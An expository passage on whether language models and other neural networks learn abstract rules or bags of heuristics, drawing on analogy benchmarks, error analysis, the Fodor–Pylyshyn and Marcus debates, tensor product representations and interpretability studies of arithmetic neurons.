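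So the procedure for solving the analogy may be partly in the text the model writes. The network's weights still have to produce each step and choose the next one, but no single pass through the layers has to contain the whole rule. When GPT-4 runs code, even less of the procedure is in the network, because the code interpreter looks up the letters. This is why GPT-5.4's score doesn't refute the earlier findings. Lewis and Mitchell deliberately tested models that answered at once, and left models trained to reason for later work.

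Researchers could test the role of the model's written reasoning much as they test activations, by changing it and letting the model continue. If they change "two places" to "three places" and the answer depends on that text, the answer should change from kwbt to kwbn. If the model still answers kwbt, it either corrected the error or worked out the answer in some other way.

### Which mistakes would reveal a shortcut?

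GPT-5.4 can't have relied on the usual alphabet or on literal copying, but its score doesn't show what it did instead. It could have subtracted positions, as GPT-4's code did, or moved along the list one letter at a time.

Matching people's accuracy doesn't mean that a model solves problems the way people do. In *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024) gave people and models problems such as "square: C C C, rectangle: c c c, circle: C C, oval: ?", where the answer is "c c". The best models did as well as people in several conditions, but changing the order of the lines or adding an irrelevant one affected models more than people. Musker and colleagues conclude that the models may show how analogical reasoning could work, but probably not how it works in people.

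Wrong answers are more informative, provided that researchers record what they were. These are some possible answers to "qahv → qahm, kwbf → ?".

| Answer | What would produce it |
|---|---|
| kwbt | The intended rule |
| kwbm | Replacing the last letter with m |
| kwbh | Moving two places in the usual alphabet |
| kwbz | Always moving one place, or miscounting |
| kwbn | Miscounting in the other direction |

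A solver that has the rule but miscounts should sometimes give z and sometimes n, and make more mistakes as the distance grows. A solver that always moves one place would give z every time and get every one-place problem of this kind right.

GPT-4 with code made a mistake of the second kind. In the preprint of their reply, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) describe problems whose answer extends a sequence with the letter two places after the last one. GPT-4 got nine out of ten wrong because it assumed the distance was one place and didn't use code to check. It measured the distance only once, and got that problem right. So the same model could apply the rule on some problems and use a default on others.

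Some answers marked wrong follow a valid rule. In "bfghi → efghi, hirkl → ?", the intended rule is to repair the sequence, which gives hijkl. But "replace the first letter with e" also fits the example, and gives eirkl. In the preprint, GPT-4 with code failed all ten repair problems at a distance of two places, and every wrong answer followed some valid alternative. Qwen3.8-27B's 3% on the same type of problem might also reflect a different choice of rule. Long and colleagues report only accuracy, so their results can't show whether it does.

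Right answers can come from an unintended rule too. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, asked models to solve visual puzzles shown as grids of numbers and to state the rule they had used. In one puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle of the input. Claude Sonnet 4 got it right with a rule that sorted the least frequent values by the numbers that happened to stand for the colours. About 27% of the right answers from OpenAI's o3 came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's, although the rules for roughly 19% of people's right answers couldn't be classified.

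The opposite happened when the models saw the puzzles as images. The model o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of them but produced the right grid for only 29.2%. It seems to have found the rule for some puzzles but made errors in applying it, which a score based on the grids alone would have hidden. A stated rule doesn't prove how a model reached its answer, but Beger and colleagues found that the grid matched the stated rule in over 90% of the cases they examined.

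Testing the same rule on many inputs is another way to tell the two apart. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, built 1,600 grid puzzles with ten test inputs each. The best model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the inputs. It solved at least one input in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%.

If the model had every rule and made random errors at the same rate throughout, it would have solved all ten inputs in about 1% of the puzzles and would almost never have failed all ten. Its successes are therefore concentrated in certain puzzles. On the rest, it may have a rule that covers only some inputs, or the right rule in a form that is hard to carry out. Running the same inputs several times would help distinguish these explanations, because a partial rule should fail on the same inputs each time, while random errors should fall on different ones.

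Mondorf and colleagues tested the first explanation on a small transformer trained from scratch on these puzzles by giving it more examples. It solved all ten inputs in 2% of the puzzles when given three examples per puzzle, and in 58% when given 24. Many of its failures with three examples probably came from rules that fitted those examples by accident and that the extra examples ruled out.

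## Does finding such a procedure mean the network has learned an abstract rule?

People who disagree about this question often use "abstract rule" in different senses. Someone who says that a network has learned the rule ABA could mean any of these:

1. It works for any token. The network completes the pattern whichever tokens fill A and B.
2. Its variables have their own internal representation. Something in the activations stands for role A and stays much the same when the token changes.
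3. That representation causes the answer. If a researcher changes only the role, the answer changes to match.
4. The rule combines with other rules. For example, the network can repeat the first item and then move it on by one letter.
5. The network can follow rules that were absent from its training, such as ABCB, after seeing an example.

A system can satisfy some of these and fail others. Here is a program that handles ABA and ABB:

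```
role   = A if third == first else B
answer = fourth if role == A else fifth
```

For "iac ilege iac ks ixe", the program sets `role` to A and returns "ks". It would do the same with tokens nobody has ever used. The variable `role` is separate from the tokens, and overwriting it with B changes the answer to "ixe". But the program can't combine rules. In "c k d m r", the example repeats the first letter and advances it by one place in the alphabet, so the answer should be "n", but the program returns "r". It also fails on the pattern ABCB, returning "ks" instead of "ixe" after "iac ilege yi ilege ks ixe ptest".

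Now suppose the second line compares the third token with the first again instead of reading `role`. The answers stay the same, and a probe would still find `role` without error, but overwriting `role` would not change the answers.

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, may have found a real case of this in a 7-billion-parameter model doing addition. Linear probes could read the carries from the model's activations. Dalton then tried to swap the carry between paired problems that had opposite carries into one column, chosen so that only that column's digit should change. In the fully trained model, distributed alignment search produced the predicted answer for 12.5% of 64 pairs, and plain patching produced it for none. The carry may be unused, like `role` in the altered program. But the swaps may have missed the right place,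 or the model may spread the carry over more of the network than they reached.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn: structure or mere implementation

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) argued against connectionism, which tries to explain the mind with networks of simple units. They defended what they called the Classical view, that thinking operates on symbols that combine into larger structures, as words combine into sentences.

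Their main argument starts from what they call systematicity. Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". This follows if the two thoughts consist of the same parts in different places. It wouldn't follow if people learned English from an enormous phrase book, because they could learn any entry without the others. A network with one unit for "John as the one who loves" and an unrelated unit for "John as the one loved" is like the phrase book, because having the first unit doesn't explain why the network should also have the second.

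Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that a network without structured representations can't explain systematicity, while a network that has them only shows how to build a symbol system out of units. They don't object to building one that way, but they deny that it would be a new theory of the mind. A VAX, a computer of the time, is also a network of switching elements, but nobody concludes from this that its programs work by spreading excitation.

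Classical theories of cognition do not require the rule to be written down anywhere. A Classical machine can have its whole program wired in, as long as the data it works on are explicit. Failing to find a statement of the ABA rule in a transformer's weights would therefore not be evidence against the transformer being a symbol system. That depends on whether its activations contain parts, such as roles and tokens, that the network can rearrange.

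Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that connectionists had already made many attempts to represent structure in networks, so structure can't be the main point of disagreement. The remaining charge, that such networks are a "mere implementation" of a Classical system, proved hard to settle. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) notes that several models seemed to explain systematicity without implementing a Classical system, but that it was generally unclear whether they really did.

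One problem is that "implements" can be too easy to satisfy. If every network that generalises systematically counts as an implementation of a symbol system, no network could be a counterexample, and we learn nothing about a network's internals by calling it an implementation. Researchers need separate evidence that the network has the symbol system's variables and uses them. They must also limit how they match variables to activations, because with a flexible enough mapping they could find almost any algorithm in almost any network.

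### Marcus: operations over variables

Marcus (2001) offers a more concrete test in *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of *The Algebraic Mind*. Suppose someone shows you that 1010 goes with 1010, 0100 with 0100, 1110 with 1110 and 0000 with 0000, and asks what goes with 1111. Nearly everyone says 1111. The answer 1110 fits the examples just as well, because every output so far ended in 0. When Marcus trained a small multilayer perceptron on inputs ending in 0, it generally output 1110.

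The reason lies in the standard training method, backpropagation. Each step changes the weight from input i to unit j by

$$\Delta w_{ij}=\eta\,\delta_j\,x_i$$

where x_i is the input's activation, δ_j is the error signal at the unit, and η is the learning rate. If the last digit is always 0, then x_i is always 0 and the weights leading from it never change. The output side has a similar problem, because the weights into each output unit depend on that unit's own errors. Learning to copy three digits therefore teaches the network almost nothing about copying the fourth.

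Training on both values of the fourth digit doesn't necessarily help. Marcus trained another network to invert all 16 possible four-digit binary inputs when a switch was off, and to copy those ending in 0 when it was on. The fourth digit took both values many times during training, but the network still couldn't copy 1111.

In Marcus's terms, people who answer 1111 are performing an operation over a variable. They apply "output equals input" to any input, familiar or not, rather than looking up the answer in a table. A system that does this must distinguish variables from their values, represent relations between variables, assign values to variables, apply an operation to any value, and learn such relations from examples.

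Marcus and colleagues also tested seven-month-old infants on the patterns that later studies gave to language models. After hearing two minutes of ABA sequences such as "ga na ga" and "li ti li", the infants attended longer to new sequences that broke the pattern, such as "wo fe fe", than to ones that kept it, such as "wo fe wo". All the test syllables were new, so the infants must have learned something about the pattern itself.

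Networks could still have rules. A network with one input unit connected to one output unit by a weight of 1 copies any number it receives. Marcus says that this network implements a rule, and points out that a larger network with one such connection per digit has essentially the same wiring as a copy circuit in a computer chip.

### Does the perceptron weaken the case for symbols?

The perceptron in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* learned ABA and ABB without attention. This does not refute Marcus, because his networks failed to transfer a mapping learned on some input units to others, and the perceptron did not have to do that. It received embeddings, so all tokens shared the same input units.

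The result weakens the idea that a network needs parts designed for handling symbols. Its effect on the case for symbols themselves depends on how one interprets what the perceptron learned. By Marcus's standard, a perceptron that handles every token alike has implemented a rule, so its success would be another example of symbols in a network. The similar solutions reached by such different architectures could even suggest that the task requires something like a role variable.

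A program with the variables A and B generated the training prompts, so a network that learns to imitate it closely may end up with states that correspond to those variables. Such states would be better evidence about the source of the data than about how networks work in general. To show that a network can do without symbols, researchers would need to find one that applies the pattern to new tokens just as freely but has no role variable that careful interventions can detect. If every network that lost its role variable also lost the ability to apply the pattern this freely, that would support the claim that symbols are necessary.

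### Symbols in the mechanism or in the problem

Webb and colleagues hold that symbol-like mechanisms can emerge from training without being built in, and they consider role representations in large models an example. Li and Webb suspect that their small transformers lacked some of the heads found in large models because they were trained on too few rules, with too little uncertainty about which one applied, but they haven't tested this.

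In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (preprint 2025, published 2026), Griffiths, Lake and colleagues ask what kind of explanation symbols provide. Researchers have long argued that human thought must rely on symbols because people combine ideas freely, produce new sentences and learn from little data. Neural networks now do much of this too. For example, about 67% of the sentences GPT-2 produced had a syntactic structure that appeared nowhere in its training data. So these abilities no longer show that the mechanism behind them is symbolic, in networks or in people.

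Griffiths and colleagues still think that symbols are needed to describe the problem being solved, the top level of Marr's scheme. Grammar, logic and arithmetic specify the right answers, and a network may approximate those answers by other means. They also observe that networks show human-like abilities of this kind only after training on data from symbolic systems, such as language and computer code. Showing that the mechanism itself is symbolic would require better diagnostic tasks or an examination of the network's internal computations.

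This is compatible with Webb's view, and Webb is one of the authors. A role representation found by intervention is the sort of evidence they ask for. Another author, McCoy, led *Embers of Autoregression* (2024), which argues that being trained to predict text continues to shape what language models do. On this view, a model can do better at a deterministic task when the answer is common text. GPT-4 counts 30 letters more accurately than 29, which looks like an example of this.

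Griffiths and colleagues accept that training statistics can interfere with systematic reasoning, but point out that people have a similar weakness. Whether people believe an argument's conclusion influences whether they judge the argument logically valid. No human reasoner meets the standard of being free from such influences, so we can't use it to tell whether networks differ from people, but we can still use it to test whether either follows the rule exactly.

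### Does an approximate variable count?

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, provide the most direct evidence on this. They test whether a network's vectors have the form of a tensor product representation, which pairs each item, or filler, with a role. If f_i is the vector for a filler and r_i the vector for its role, the whole structure has the vector

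$$E=W\Big(\sum_i f_i\otimes r_i\Big)+b$$

where ⊗ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other, and W and b only stretch, rotate and shift the result. As a simple case, let A, B and C be the numbers 1, 2 and 3, let the roles "first" and "second" be (1,0) and (0,1), and leave out W and b. Then CA is 3(1,0) + 1(0,1) = (3,1), while AC is (1,3). To change CA into BA, subtract 3(1,0) and add 2(1,0), which gives (2,1).

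McCoy and colleagues trained a model of this form to imitate a network's vectors, and used it to calculate such edits. In OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20b, one edit moved "clever" from the object to the subject of "The spy helped the clever poet", and the network gave the answer that fits "The clever spy helped the poet". Across 31 kinds of edit in arithmetic, logic, code and language, the edits worked 90.3% of the time on average.

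They take this as support for limitivism, Smolensky's 1988 proposal that networks approximate symbol systems without being exactly symbolic. A true symbol system, they argue, would have responded correctly to every edit. The failures alone don't establish this, because the imitation was also imperfect and the edits may have caused some of them. Another result is harder to attribute to faulty edits. A separate network, trained to reconstruct sentences from GPT-OSS's vector at the full stop, was right 71% of the time with the real vectors and 96% of the time with the idealised versions. The real vectors seem to contain the symbolic structure in a blurred form.

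A variable can be approximate and still count as a variable. The voltages in a computer chip are never exactly at the levels that represent 0 and 1, but the chip works because each stage pushes them back towards one level or the other. A network that does something similar could use its approximate roles in long chains of steps, but without that correction, errors will build up. With a 90.3% chance of success at each step and independent errors, all of ten steps would succeed only about 36% of the time.

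Which inputs cause errors also matters. An operation over a variable, as Marcus defines it, works the same way whether or not its input is familiar. Errors spread evenly over common and rare tokens are therefore compatible with a noisy rule, while errors concentrated on rare tokens suggest that the network's "variable" still depends on what fills it. McCoy and colleagues suggest that some deviations may even be useful, because they let one system handle both exact structure and the looser patterns of language.

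A clean variable also doesn't guarantee that a network can use it with new material. Earlier research found that networks trained on sentences where "hedgehog" appeared only as the subject often made mistakes when it was the object. McCoy and colleagues offer a possible explanation. Word vectors can be arranged so that king − man + woman equals queen. But if "queen" had been missing from the training data, training would not have moved its vector to the right place. The other words would still form a regular pattern, but it wouldn't extend to "queen".

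The researchers' test of new combinations doesn't settle whether GPT-OSS has learned an abstract rule. They withheld certain pairings, such as a particular word as the subject, from the model that imitates GPT-OSS, but not from GPT-OSS itself. The imitation usually predicted the missing pairings well above chance, so GPT-OSS's representations of the pairings it has learned follow a regular pattern. The test doesn't show whether GPT-OSS would represent a truly new pairing in the same way.

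### Could a collection of heuristics look like a rule?

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found that language models do arithmetic through a process that looks much less like a rule than their answers suggest. The study examined how Llama 3 8B and three other models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =" without writing out any steps. About 200 feed-forward neurons in each later layer were enough for most of the performance. Each neuron responds to a simple numerical pattern and slightly raises the scores of certain answers. For instance, one responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range.

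A hypothetical example shows how such neurons could together produce the exact answer to 226 − 68. Suppose one neuron favours results from 150 to 180, another favours results ending in 8, and a third favours results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The results that fit the first two are 158, 168 and 178, and of these only 158, the correct answer, fits the third.

Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to heuristics of this kind. When they switched off all the neurons for one heuristic, accuracy on the problems it covers fell from about 95% to about 66% on average, and it fell less on other problems. They conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics", neither a robust algorithm nor a memorised table. When the model got a problem wrong, the relevant neurons were usually present but contributed too little to the right answer.

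An algorithm can also combine partial clues. In the modular addition networks, each frequency only narrows down the answer, and summing their contributions identifies it. But all the frequencies follow one formula, which covers every pair of numbers, whereas Llama's neurons fit many separate patterns, some of which fail on inputs they should cover. Nobody has found a formula that generates all these patterns. However, as Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge, researchers chose which patterns to look for, so they might have missed such a formula.

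Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found more order in the same kind of neurons. They looked for separate groups that handle the units, tens and hundreds digits. In one example, they ran the model on 347 + 231 = 578 but replaced the activations of the units group with those from 261 + 512 = 773. The model then answered 573, so only the last digit changed. For addition in Llama 3 8B, these swaps gave exactly the intended answer 51% of the time for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds.

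This could mean that the heuristics are parts of a more systematic procedure, in which each group of neurons adds one column. But the main experiments left out problems with carries, and without carries the columns are independent. The carry turns separate column sums into an algorithm for addition, and Dalton could read the carry from a model but not control it.

Heuristics can also be abstract in some respects. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compared problems written in symbols, words and computer code, and found that neurons mostly implemented matching heuristics in all three, though less consistently for division. A neuron that responds whenever the result is between 150 and 180, however the problem is written, is abstract with respect to notation but still covers only a small range of numbers.

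One way to tell a bag of heuristics from a rule is to test the network outside that range. A neuron for results between 150 and 180 doesn't help when the answer is 4,158, whereas column addition works for numbers of any length. Nikankin and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B only on numbers up to about 1,000, each of which is a single token for that model. Similarly, a network could handle ABA with one detector for each group of familiar tokens, and testing it on entirely new tokens would reveal this. Length is a less fair test when the model has to answer immediately, because even a correct procedure can run out of layers, as the tree-climbing network's did on long paths.

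A model may also use both heuristics and an abstract rule. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) finds that models use heuristics to compare quantities, but notes that they could also be doing exact computation and that its methods can't identify a single algorithm. So a model that uses heuristics on one set of problems may still use a rule on another. Switching off the heuristics would show which problems the model can solve without them.
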